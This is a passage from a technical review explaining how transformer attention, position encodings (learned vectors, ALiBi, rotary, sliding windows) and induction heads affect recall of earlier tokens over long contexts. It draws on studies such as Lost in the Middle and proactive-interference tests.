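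In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) measured how the sink's share of attention changes with length. They trained models of about one million parameters on artificial sequences of 96 tokens, then tested them on sequences of up to 768. For ordinary softmax attention, they found that the first token's share fell from 0.316 to 0.126. But it rose from about 30 to about 97 times an even share, which they took to be one divided by the length. They interpreted this rise as the sink getting worse with length.

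That baseline is too low because their measure averages over all positions, and an even share is much larger at early positions, where there are few tokens to attend to. The last column below shows the even share averaged over the same positions.

| Length in tokens | First token's share | Relative to 1/length | Relative to the averaged even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.316 | 30 | 7 |
| 192 | 0.239 | 46 | 9 |
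| 384 | 0.183 | 70 | 13 |
| 768 | 0.126 | 97 | 16 |

The ratio still rises, but by a factor of about two instead of three. It can rise even if the heads don't favour the first token more strongly. In the simple formula, when the number of competitors grows from 16 to 1,024, a token with a constant lead of 5 goes from 15 to 130 times an even share, even though its weight falls from 0.90 to 0.13.

The sink share also varied widely between seeds, with three training runs of the same model giving 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405 at 96 tokens. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the model only to answer the question at the end of each sequence, instead of predicting every token, the share dropped to about 0.05 in all three runs and recall stayed the same. This fits the explanation by Xiao and colleagues, since a model that has to make a prediction at every position will often have nothing useful to attend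 to. Recall was between 26% and 35% at all four lengths, and guessing among the values in the sequence would score 25%, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether sinks harm recall.

In larger models, the sink can take nearly half of all attention. Qiu and colleagues (cited by Rizwan and colleagues) measured a model with 15 billion parameters that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average and 83% in one layer. Adding a learned gate, which lets a head output almost nothing, cut the average to 4.8%.

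### Scaling scores with the logarithm of length

Since the lead that a token needs grows with ln n, one remedy for dilution is to multiply all scores by a factor that also grows with ln n. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) first tested whether a model would learn this by itself. He trained a 162-million-parameter model on sequences of 1,024 tokens, with a separate learnable number for each context size from 1 to 1,024. Each number helped set how strongly the heads' scores were multiplied at that size. After training, the numbers closely followed a logarithmic curve. This suggests that dilution already handicaps ordinary attention at lengths below 1,024, since training would otherwise not have favored sharper attention as the context grew.

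Scalable-Softmax builds this in by multiplying each score by s·ln n, where n is the number of tokens in the context and s is a number that each head learns. With equal competitors, the weight on a token with lead g becomes approximately

weight = 1 / (1 + n^(1 − s·g))

As the context grows, a token's weight rises towards 1 if its lead is greater than 1/s, falls towards 0 if its lead is smaller, and stays at one half if its lead is exactly 1/s. For models that had already been trained with the ordinary softmax, Nakanishi started s at 0.168, which makes the threshold about 5.95. At that value of s, the weight of a token with a lead of 8 rises from 0.72 against 16 competitors to 0.92 against 1,024, whereas with the ordinary softmax it would fall from 0.99 to 0.74. The weight of a token with a lead of 5 still falls, from 0.39 to 0.25.

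Within the training length, Scalable-Softmax lowered the training loss by only about 0.008, less than Thamma and Heilbron did by making attention on distant tokens fade. Evidently, two changes with opposite effects on attention can both lower the average loss a little.

The large gains came in much longer contexts. When Nakanishi hid a seven-digit number in 8,000 tokens of text, the ordinary model gave it almost no attention and could not retrieve it, while the model with Scalable-Softmax often could. For this test he had also changed a position-encoding setting without retraining, which hurt the ordinary model even in short contexts. The gap between the two models is therefore larger than dilution alone would produce.

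*Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also tested Scalable-Softmax, using several position encodings, and found that it helped almost all of them in contexts longer than those used in training. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that scaling with ln n is necessary to keep attention sharp as the context grows. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) instead adjusts each score according to the token's position, and reports better language modelling at a range of training lengths.

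### What an attention curve can show

Researchers were arguing about what attention weights mean before most of this work existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with another measure of importance, based on how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. They also found that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions, so the original weights could not be the only explanation of the output.

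Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. The alternative weights did poorly in one of their tests, so the existence of such weights doesn't prove that the learned ones are meaningless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that if the aim is to find out which input tokens matter for a prediction, there is no reason to prefer attention weights to methods designed for that purpose.

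For an early token such as "boats", an attention curve shows how much a head draws directly on that token's position. If the weight is close to zero in every head of a layer, that layer takes almost nothing directly from that position. Checking this requires looking at each head separately. The best evidence that attention tracks recall also comes from single heads. In Nakanishi's test, the model was much more likely to retrieve the number when at least one head gave it a large weight, though the match was not perfect. The rising recall in Dangal and Shakya's experiment suggests that the average over all heads is a much weaker guide.

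Even when direct attention to "boats" falls, the word may still have influence through other tokens. Barbero and colleagues derived an upper limit on how strongly one token can affect another. Up to a constant, the limit is found by multiplying the attention weights along each route through the layers and adding the results for all routes. Suppose that in one layer each of 500 filler tokens gives "boats" a weight of 0.01. In the next layer, the final position gives "boats" 0.001 and each filler token 0.0015. The direct route contributes 0.001, while the routes through the filler contribute 500 × 0.01 × 0.0015 = 0.0075. Although the filler reduces direct attention to "boats", it also provides most of the routes by which "boats" can still affect the final position.

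Attention also does not show the direction of an effect. A head that attends to "boats" might make the word more likely, because it has just occurred, or less likely, because an instruction forbids it. The attention weight could be the same in both cases. To find the direction, one has to change or remove the word and measure whether the probability of "boats" rises or falls.

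## How do position encodings make distance matter?

The attention formula has no term for distance, so a transformer needs a position encoding to treat a word 16 tokens back differently from one 1,024 tokens back. Of the three encodings described here, only ALiBi has a penalty that always grows with distance. With learned position vectors or rotary encoding, attention can fall with distance but does not have to. Some newer models also have layers that cannot attend to distant tokens, although information from those tokens can still arrive through other tokens and layers.

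### Learned position vectors

GPT-2 and OPT store one learned vector for each position in the context window. Before the first layer, the model adds the vector for position 5 to the vector of the fifth token, and so on for every token. The heads then compute queries and keys from these sums. Write x for a token's own vector, p for its position vector, and q( ) and k( ) for the steps that produce queries and keys. Leaving out the rescaling that real models apply, the score between the current position i and an earlier position j in the first layer is

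q(xᵢ + pᵢ) · k(xⱼ + pⱼ) = q(xᵢ)·k(xⱼ) + q(xᵢ)·k(pⱼ) + q(pᵢ)·k(xⱼ) + q(pᵢ)·k(pⱼ)

The first term compares the two words, the last compares the two positions, and the middle terms mix words with positions. None of them has to shrink as i and j move apart, so the built-in penalty is 0 at distances of both 16 and 128. A model can still learn to prefer nearby tokens. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements, attention fell slightly more steeply with distance in GPT-2 than in Llama-3.2-1B, which uses rotary encoding.

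GPT-2 has no value for a distance of 1,024 because it has 1,024 position vectors, so its first and last positions are only 1,023 tokens apart. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) note in *Train Short, Test Long* that a model with learned positions cannot encode a position beyond its last vector. OPT has 2,048 positions, so a distance of 1,024 fits within its range.

Learned position vectors also make absolute position matter. If we put 500 tokens of unrelated text before an instruction, the distance from the instruction to the point where we measure stays the same. But both now have different position vectors than before, which could by itself change the result.

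### ALiBi: a penalty for every token of distance

BLOOM, an open multilingual model, uses ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", which Press and colleagues introduced. It has no position vectors. Instead, each head subtracts a penalty from every attention score just before the softmax:

new score = score − m × distance

The slope m is a fixed number that differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, down to 1/256. With n heads, the first slope is 2^(−8/n) and each later slope is the previous one times that number, so the last is always 1/256. The 16 heads in each layer of BLOOM-560M have slopes from 0.71 to 1/256.

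Subtracting a penalty from a score divides e^score by e^penalty. The table gives the penalty for three of the eight slopes, with the resulting factor in brackets.

| Slope | Distance 16 | Distance 128 | Distance 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 (0.0003) | 64 (about 10⁻²⁸) | 512 (below 10⁻²²²) |
| 1/16 | 1 (0.37) | 8 (0.0003) | 64 (about 10⁻²⁸) |
| 1/256 | 0.06 (0.94) | 0.5 (0.61) | 4 (0.018) |

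With ALiBi, a token's attention weight depends on the penalties on competing tokens as well as its own. Suppose "boats" is 1,024 tokens back and all the tokens after it have equal scores before the penalty. In the head with slope 1/256, the score for "boats" must start 9.5 above theirs for it to hold half the attention weight, compared with 6.9 without the penalty. This increase is smaller than the penalty of 4 on "boats" because most of the later tokens are also some way back and lose weight. At a distance of 128 tokens, the required lead rises only from 4.9 to 5.1.

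In the head with slope 1/2, "boats" would need a lead of about 513 at a distance of 1,024, so in practice this head attends only to the last few tokens. At the same distance, the three gentlest slopes in BLOOM-560M require leads of 9.5, 10.9 and 12.9. So probably no more than two or three of the 16 heads in a layer can attend directly to a word that far back, and only if its score is very high.

Press and colleagues wanted to train a model on short texts and use it on long ones. They fixed the slopes in advance because learned slopes did not work well on texts longer than those in training. They used ALiBi to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. On texts of 2,048 tokens, it matched a model that had been trained at that length with the original transformer's fixed position vectors.

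In smaller models trained on 1,024-token sequences of Wikipedia text, fixed position vectors stopped helping about 50 tokens past the training length, and rotary encoding stopped helping about 100 tokens past it. For most encodings, then, the training length is a soft limit even when the formula allows longer inputs.

### Rotary encoding: turning pairs of coordinates

*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes rotary encoding as the most common strategy for standard attention. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *RoFormer*, and *Of All StrIPEs* (2025) lists GPT-NeoX and the Llama family among the models that use it. Pythia and Qwen also use it.

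A head first splits its query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, then takes the dot product as usual. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. If the arrow at position i turns by iθ and the one at position j by jθ, the angle between them changes by (i − j)θ, so only the distance matters. Each pair therefore adds

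length of query arrow × length of key arrow × cos(φ + distance × θ)

to the score, where φ is the angle between the arrows before any turning. Suppose a pair turns by 0.01 radians per token and its arrows point the same way before turning. With the query at position 1,030 and the key at position 6, the arrows end up 10.24 radians apart. At positions 2,030 and 1,006 they are the same 10.24 radians apart, so the score is the same.

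Each pair turns at its own speed. For a key with d entries, pair k turns by base^(−2(k−1)/d) radians per token, and Su and colleagues set the base to 10,000. A key with 128 entries has 64 pairs. The fastest turns by 1 radian per token, while the slowest turns by about 0.12 radians, or 7 degrees, over 1,024 tokens. The table gives the cosine for five of the pairs when φ is 0, so that each starts at its maximum of 1.

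| Pair | Radians per token | Distance 16 | Distance 128 | Distance 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.96 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.97 | −0.29 |
| 33 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.29 | −0.69 |
| 49 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.000115 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In rotary position encoding, each pair of dimensions rotates at its own speed, so its contribution to the attention score oscillates with distance rather than simply fading. The fastest pair completes a cycle every few tokens and happens to be almost perfectly aligned again at a distance of 1,024 tokens, while the slowest pair has barely rotated by then.

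### Does rotary encoding make attention decay?

Su and colleagues claimed that the attention score falls as words get farther apart, and counted this as an advantage because distant words should have less to do with each other. Their argument is about the sum over all pairs of dimensions. The cosines in this sum all start at 1, but they diverge as the distance grows and increasingly cancel. If all 64 pairs start aligned and have equal lengths, the score drops to 62% of its starting value at a distance of 16, 33% at 128 and 20% at 1,024.

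For other queries and keys, Su and colleagues derived an upper limit on the size of the score. This limit tends to fall with distance, but the score itself may not. The limit also applies to negative scores, and a token gets more attention when its negative score shrinks towards zero.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim because it assumes that queries and keys are already aligned. If the two start out misaligned, turning them can bring them together. For example, suppose that the arrows in pair 49 start 1.024 radians apart, in the direction that the turning corrects. The pair then contributes 52% of its maximum at distance 0 and 100% at distance 1,024, the reverse of its row in the table.

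A proof about rotary position encodings shows that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose score, computed over the whole vector, is highest at exactly that distance. A second proof shows that if the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers from a bell curve, the average score is zero at every distance, so it doesn't decay as distance grows.

These proofs establish what rotary encoding allows. Barbero and colleagues studied how a trained model uses it by measuring the lengths of the arrows in Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations. An arrow's length limits how much its pair can add to the score. The slow pairs had the longest arrows on average in every layer, and the fast pairs contributed noticeably mainly in the first and last layers. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with this.

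The heads that relied on fast pairs attended by position alone. One of them always attends to the previous token. A head can do this if its key is the query rotated by one step. The fastest pair then contributes most to the attention score at a distance of 1, and only 54% as much at distances of 0 and 2. The contribution of the slow pairs hardly changes over such distances, and Barbero and colleagues think heads use them to match content. The apostrophe head from the previous section seems to use fast pairs to check the previous token and slow pairs to attend to the start marker otherwise.

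If the slow pairs carry content, their slight turning should not help. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training models of 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not turn. Perplexity fell slightly on Wikipedia text, from 4.46 to 4.44, and stayed the same on a collection of instructions. The gain is too small to prove much, but these models clearly did not need any decay from those pairs. Removing position encoding altogether raised perplexity on Wikipedia to 4.86.

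*Beyond Real* (2025) still lists decay over long contexts as a property of rotary encoding. In *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, Shen, Yin and colleagues agree that the decay exists but find that it breaks down beyond the training length. They suspect this happens because many queries and keys form obtuse angles. This fits the objection about misalignment, because a query and key at an obtuse angle lower the score, and rotating one relative to the other can raise it again.

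Whether a head's attention score falls with distance depends on which pairs of coordinates it uses. If a head matches "boats" through aligned fast and medium pairs, its score falls with distance. If it matches through the slowest pairs, the score barely changes over 1,024 tokens. A larger base makes more of the pairs slow. With 128 entries per key, 30 of the 64 pairs turn by less than one radian over 1,024 tokens at Llama 3's base of 500,000, compared with 15 at a base of 10,000. GPT-NeoX and Pythia turn only a quarter of the coordinates in each query and key, so distance doesn't affect the other three-quarters.

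### Layers that cannot attend to early tokens

The encodings described so far change an early token's score but leave the token available to every head. A sliding window limits a layer to a fixed number of recent tokens and gives older ones a weight of exactly 0. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models whose layers alternate between a window of 128 tokens and full attention. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers, so 12 cannot attend directly to an instruction more than 128 tokens back. Each head also has a learned number in the denominator of the softmax, which lets the head give almost no weight to all the tokens it can attend to.

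A window limits how far information can move in one layer, but information can move further over several layers. In the first windowed layer, a token can take in information about "boats" from up to 127 tokens earlier. In the next windowed layer, another token up to 127 positions later can take in that information from the first token. Covering 1,024 tokens this way takes nine layers, so the 12 windowed layers of gpt-oss-20b would be enough in principle. Each of the full-attention layers between them can cover the same distance on its own.

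Some evidence suggests that such relays work in practice. Sun and colleagues tested a model with 256-token attention, and it kept improving as its context grew to about 1,000 tokens. A relay may lose detail at each step, though, so it may not preserve a particular word.

Other models replace most of their attention layers with layers that need less computation. LFM2, a family of small models from Liquid AI, mostly uses short convolutions. Each convolution layer combines a token's vector with those of the two tokens before it, using learned weights, and multiplies the result by numbers that depend on the input. LFM2-350M has ten of these layers and six attention layers. Together, the ten convolutions can carry information at most 20 tokens, so anything from further back has to pass through at least one attention layer. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), a few attention layers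 are enough for long-range retrieval, and adding other long-range mechanisms brought no further benefit.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar change in larger models, where Qwen3-Next and later Qwen3.5 kept full attention only in every fourth layer. The other layers summarise the earlier text in a fixed-size memory that each added token has to share, so "boats" has no separate entry that a head could look up later. Qwen3-14B, which Mann and colleagues tested, is an older model with ordinary attention in every layer.

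### How the causal mask favours early tokens

So far, distance has either hurt an early token or made no difference. The causal mask, the rule that no token can attend to later ones, helps early tokens instead. An early token can influence the final position directly and through every token in between, so it has far more indirect routes than a late token.

Take three tokens and suppose that each one divides its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the third position consists of one-third of each token. In the second layer it again averages all three positions, but the first position still contains only the first token, and the second position is already half made up of it. The first token's share of the third position is therefore

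1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.61

and the shares of the second and third tokens are 0.28 and 0.11. After a third layer, the first token's share is 0.79.

For 1,024 tokens and two layers, the same calculation gives the fifth token 5.4 times an even share at the final position and the thousandth token about a fortieth of an even share. So an instruction at the start of a prompt has an advantage from its position alone.

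Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share at every position approaches 1, regardless of the text, so the share of every other token, including the fifth, shrinks toward 0. A sliding window slows this down but does not prevent it.

With a penalty for distance, the two effects compete. For a network where every layer has the same ALiBi slope m, Wu and colleagues found that the influence of a token at distance x is roughly proportional to

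(number of routes through the layers) × e^(−m·x)

The number of routes grows with the distance x while the second factor shrinks, so influence first rises with distance and then falls. It peaks at x = t / (e^m − 1), where t is the number of layers minus one and m is the slope. With 24 layers, the peak is about 35 tokens back for a slope of 1/2 and nearly 5,900 tokens back for a slope of 1/256. In the second case, influence would still be rising at 1,024 tokens, even though each layer on its own gives nearby tokens more weight.

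The derivation of a similar trade-off for rotary encoding assumes that heads use only the slowest-turning pairs of dimensions and that queries and keys start almost aligned. Under these assumptions, the decay is very weak. If we set an unknown constant in the formula to 1, a pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token loses about 1% of its weight over 1,024 tokens.

These results describe a much simpler network than a real transformer. The simpler network has one attention head per layer, and each layer replaces a token's vector with the output of attention. Real transformers add that output to the existing vector, so each position keeps more of its own content, and the pull towards the first token should be weaker. The formulas also leave out constants that could shift the peak.

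Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to check the direction of the effects. Each input had eight labeled items, followed by a query that matched one of them. In the test, they placed the same item at two positions and compared accuracy when the correct label was at the earlier position with accuracy when it was at the later one. The correct position had been random in training, so the data favored neither position.

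Deeper networks still favoured earlier positions more strongly with every encoding tested. ALiBi's penalty reduced this preference considerably and rotary encoding reduced it less, as the theory predicts. But the test sequences had only eight labelled items, so the results give little evidence of how large the effect is over hundreds of tokens of real text.

### What this implies for nine models

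The nine open models that Mann and colleagues tested differ enough in design that their architecture, rather than the prohibitions, could explain some of the changes with filler length.

The longest filler would fill GPT-2's window on its own, so the software has to cut something or stop with an error. If it cuts from the front, the model never receives the prohibition. If it cuts from the end, the filler is shorter than its labeled length.

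In the table, a range gives the two tested lengths between which a change would appear, and "none" means that the design gives no reason to expect a sudden change within 1,024 tokens. Attention may still fall gradually because of dilution or a learned preference for nearby tokens.

| Model | How it handles position | Context window in tokens | Filler length where the design predicts a change |
|---|---|---|---|
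| GPT-2 Small | Learned vectors | 1,024 | Between 512 and 1,024, where the prompt outgrows the window |
| OPT-2.7B | Learned vectors | 2,048 | None |
| BLOOM-560M | ALiBi | 2,048 in training, no hard limit | No single length; heads with steep slopes lose the instruction within a few dozen tokens, and the gentlest penalty reaches 4 at 1,024 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary, on a quarter of the coordinates | 2,048 | None |
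| GPT-NeoX-20B | Rotary, on a quarter of the coordinates | 2,048 | None |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Rotary, base 500,000 | 8,192 | None |
| Qwen3-14B | Rotary | 32,768 | None |
| LFM2-350M | Short convolutions in 10 layers, rotary attention in 6 | 32,768 | Between 16 and 32, where the convolutions alone no longer reach the instruction |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Rotary, with a 128-token window in 12 of 24 layers | 131,072 | Between 64 and 128, where the instruction leaves the window |

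## How well do models recall an item after hundreds of tokens?

A transformer with full attention can repeat an item from several hundred tokens back almost perfectly if the later text contains a cue that points to it. Unrelated filler harms recall little at these distances, but similar items that share the same cue harm it far more. They can make a model give an outdated value even when the current one is near the end of the text.

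### How an induction head finds a repeated word

Suppose a text mentions "Captain Orme", continues for 500 tokens about tides, and then arrives at "Captain" again. If the name never occurred in training, a model can predict "Orme" only by looking it up in the context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two attention heads in different layers that do this together. Assuming that each word is one token, they work as follows:

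1. At the first "Orme", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the vector at "Orme". The vector now represents both "Orme" and the fact that "Captain" came before it.
2. At the second "Captain", a head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. Its keys come from the copied information, so the query matches the position that has "Captain" before it, which is the position of "Orme".
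3. The same head copies "Orme" from that position and raises its logit as the next token.

The head in steps 2 and 3 is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues define it as a head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on pairs it learned in training.

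*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the first head finds its target by position and the second by content. The first always attends to the previous token, however much filler follows. The second has to attend across all the filler, but its score depends on how well the query and key match. The position encoding can still weaken its attention to the target, as can the spread of attention over more tokens. But if an exact match scores far enough above the other tokens, it keeps most of the head's weight at 1,024 tokens.

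Induction heads appear abruptly in training. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, these heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. Over the same period, the gain in prediction between token 50 and token 500 rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models never developed induction heads, which need the output of a head in an earlier layer. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each key could include information about the previous token, one-layer models showed the same improvement.

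Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of this gain. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on somewhat larger models, which had to learn artificial token sequences from the context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The mechanism becomes more complicated in larger models, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but it still retrieves tokens by matching repeated stretches of text.

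Copying can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after induction heads formed. The models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Similarly, if a prompt contains the instruction "do not mention boats" and "mention" appears again later, an induction head that matches only that token will make "boats" more likely, because "do not" isn't part of the match.

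### Repeating a list after up to 435 tokens

*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) measured recall with short stories in which a list of nouns appears twice. In the stories, Mary writes down some words before a meeting, takes a break, and then reads the list again. The lists had 3, 5, 7 or 10 nouns, either unrelated or from one category such as birds. The two lists were separated by 26, 99, 194 or 435 tokens of ordinary narrative.

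Their measure, repeat surprisal, is the average surprisal of the nouns in the second list as a percentage of the average in the first. They left out the first noun of each list, since no earlier noun in the list could serve as a cue for it. A score of 100% means that the first list didn't help at all. As controls, they shuffled the nouns in the second list or replaced them with new ones. For ten unrelated nouns, the median scores were:

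| Second list | GPT-2 | Transformer trained on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns, shuffled | 58% | 92% |
| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

Suppose a noun has a surprisal of 15 bits in the first list, which is a probability of about 1 in 33,000. In the second list, GPT-2's 2% would be 0.3 bits, a probability of 81%. The other transformer's 88% would be 13.2 bits, a probability of still only about 1 in 9,400.

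The results on shuffled lists show how strongly GPT-2 relied on order. A model that remembered all ten nouns and guessed evenly among those still to come would have a surprisal of about 2 bits per noun, or 14% of the original 15 bits. GPT-2's surprisal was 8.7 bits, or 58%. It apparently put most of its probability on the noun that had come next in the original order, as an induction head would.

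The length of the gap hardly affected GPT-2's recall. The number of nouns also had little effect when their order stayed the same. The transformer trained on Wikipedia articles did slightly worse after longer gaps. Dangal and Shakya's retrieval test, which used single facts, showed no loss with distance between 10 and 80 tokens.

Both transformers had 12 layers and between 100 and 125 million parameters, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from training. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 million web documents, a much larger collection than the Wikipedia articles. A transformer with random weights stayed at 100%, so the design alone doesn't produce recall. Armeni and colleagues also trained smaller models on the Wikipedia articles. The ones with one or three layers benefited somewhat from a repeated list, but the order of the nouns made no difference.

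To test the role of attention, Armeni and colleagues randomly rearranged the rows of the query and key matrices in every layer of GPT-2. For ten related nouns, repeat surprisal rose from 3% to 90%, and their order no longer mattered. Recall therefore depends on learned attention patterns, although changing every layer must also disrupt much else in the model and cannot show which heads matter.

In these lists, each noun is a cue for the next. The experiment shows that GPT-2 can retrieve a word after 435 tokens when the text contains such a cue, but a word like "boats" in an instruction may have no cue later on. Its effect on ordinary predictions could fade even though the model could still retrieve it if cued.

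### Memories that do fade

Armeni and colleagues gave the same lists to an LSTM, which carries information about earlier text in a fixed-size memory. The LSTM had more parameters than either transformer, and nearly the same average prediction error on Wikipedia text as the transformer trained on the same articles. But after 26 tokens of narrative, repetition lowered its surprisal by only about 5%, and only when the nouns came from one category. The reduction was limited to nouns near the start of the list.

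When Armeni and colleagues cut the gap to four tokens, the LSTM's surprisal fell by 5% for three unrelated nouns and 4% for five. The order of the nouns made almost no difference. The LSTM seems to have retained rough information about the subject but lost the individual words.

People also forget repeated text more than GPT-2 does. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, showed people five passages of 40 to 100 words, each repeated two to four times in a row, at one word every 0.4 seconds. At intervals, the 100 participants saw the last ten words and typed the next one. In one passage, the correlation between people's and GPT-2's accuracy on individual words fell from 0.87 on the first showing to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly with each showing, whereas GPT-2 was nearly perfect from the second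 showing on.

Vaidya and colleagues found that induction-like attention in GPT-2 emerged sharply at the sixth of its 12 layers. They then gave that layer's attention scores a bias towards recent tokens that shrank with distance as a power law. After they fitted the bias to human answers on one passage, the model's accuracy also came closer to people's on the other passages. As in Thamma and Heilbron's model with fading memory, recall weakened with distance only because researchers had built that in.

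A newer comparison covers much longer distances. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) trained ordinary transformers and gated DeltaNet models, a modern design with a fixed-size memory, on texts of 2,048 tokens and then on texts of 16,384. The largest transformer and the largest DeltaNet model had the same depth and width.

In one test, a seven-digit number was placed somewhere among repetitions of a single sentence, and the model had to give the number at the end. The transformer was almost perfect up to 16,000 tokens, while gated DeltaNet failed in long contexts. Brösamle notes that the task needs little memory in principle because the filler is so repetitive. Gated DeltaNet may therefore have had room for the number in its fixed-size memory but not learned to preserve it.

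Brösamle also measured the loss on the second token of rare pairs, such as parts of names, that had already occurred in the same document. The transformer did well even when the two occurrences were far apart, while gated DeltaNet got sharply worse as the distance grew. At the longest distances, the earlier occurrence lowered gated DeltaNet's loss by 0.7 nats, which roughly doubles the probability of the right token.

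In a third test, tiny models read a list of random token pairs and then had to give the second token of each pair when shown the first. Gated DeltaNet failed once there were too many pairs. Its memory has a fixed size that all tokens share, whereas an ordinary transformer's memory grows with the text. In gated DeltaNet, it is therefore hard to separate the effect of distance from the effect of tokens competing for memory.

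These models are all small, and finding the hidden number is the easiest retrieval task in its test suite. Still, their results show that ordinary attention can recall an item from far more than 1,024 tokens back. Many recent models combine ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory, and Brösamle attributes this to the poor recall of models that have only a fixed-size memory.

### Position in longer prompts

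The best-known evidence that transformers lose information in long prompts comes from older models. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages followed by a question that only one passage answered. They then moved that passage to different positions. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the following accuracy:

| Position of the passage with the answer | Accuracy |
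|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% |
| 5th | 57.2% |
| 10th | 53.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% |
| 20th | 63.2% |

Without any passages, the model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the answer was in the middle of the prompt.

Distance alone cannot explain this curve, because accuracy was highest when the answer was in the passage farthest from the question. Liu and colleagues also made the other passages deliberately confusing by using a search system to pick those most relevant to the question that didn't contain the answer. When they used random passages instead, every model was more accurate, but accuracy still dipped when the answer was in the middle, so position had an effect of its own.

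All of these prompts were longer than 1,024 tokens. Prompts with ten passages averaged about 1,500 tokens, and those with thirty averaged about 4,400. In a second test, the model received a list of 75 to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given identifier. These prompts averaged between 3,800 and 15,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Claude 1.3 was almost perfect at every length in that test. The longer-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position among 300 pairs, but scored 100% when Liu and colleagues put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. When the identifier came only after the list, the causal mask meant that the model processed every pair before it received the identifier. Repeating the query in this way made little difference for questions about Wikipedia passages.

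Not all transformers show the U-shaped curve. Liu and colleagues found it in Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter models favoured recent text. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with later models and up to 128,000 tokens. These models generally did best with recent text, though some, such as Llama 3, still tended to favour the beginning. In long inputs, performance was often better for text in the middle than at the start.

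### Several values for one cue

In Brösamle's test with rare pairs, each first token had only one continuation. In the test with random pairs, he also gave the same first token several different continuations, and the ordinary transformer spread its prediction over them. Matching by content would produce this, since every earlier occurrence of the first token matches equally well.

By the dilution formula, the latest of k values then needs a score lead of ln(k − 1) from some other signal, such as position, to receive half the weight. The required lead is 0.7 for 3 values, 4.6 for 100 and 6.0 for 400.

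*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested how earlier items affect models' memory for later ones, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. The models read a stream of entries, such as "landform: valley" and "tools: hammer", that updated each of 46 keys between 3 and 400 times. The updates came in random order, except that the same key never appeared twice in a row. At the end, the models had to give the latest value of every key.

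Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Larger models declined more slowly. At 400 updates per key, the largest models still had fairly high accuracy, while all but one in the next size group were at zero. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one, but they came from further back as the number of updates grew. The accuracy curve resembles the logarithmic lead in the attention formula, but Wang and Sun measured answers, not attention, so the resemblance could be accidental.

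More updates also make the text longer. To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun held the stream constant at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, was nearly 100% accurate with two keys and below 5% with all 46. Input length alone is therefore not enough to cause failure. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of similar items, because the stream contained the same competing values in both cases, and only the number of answers the model had to keep apart and write out changed.

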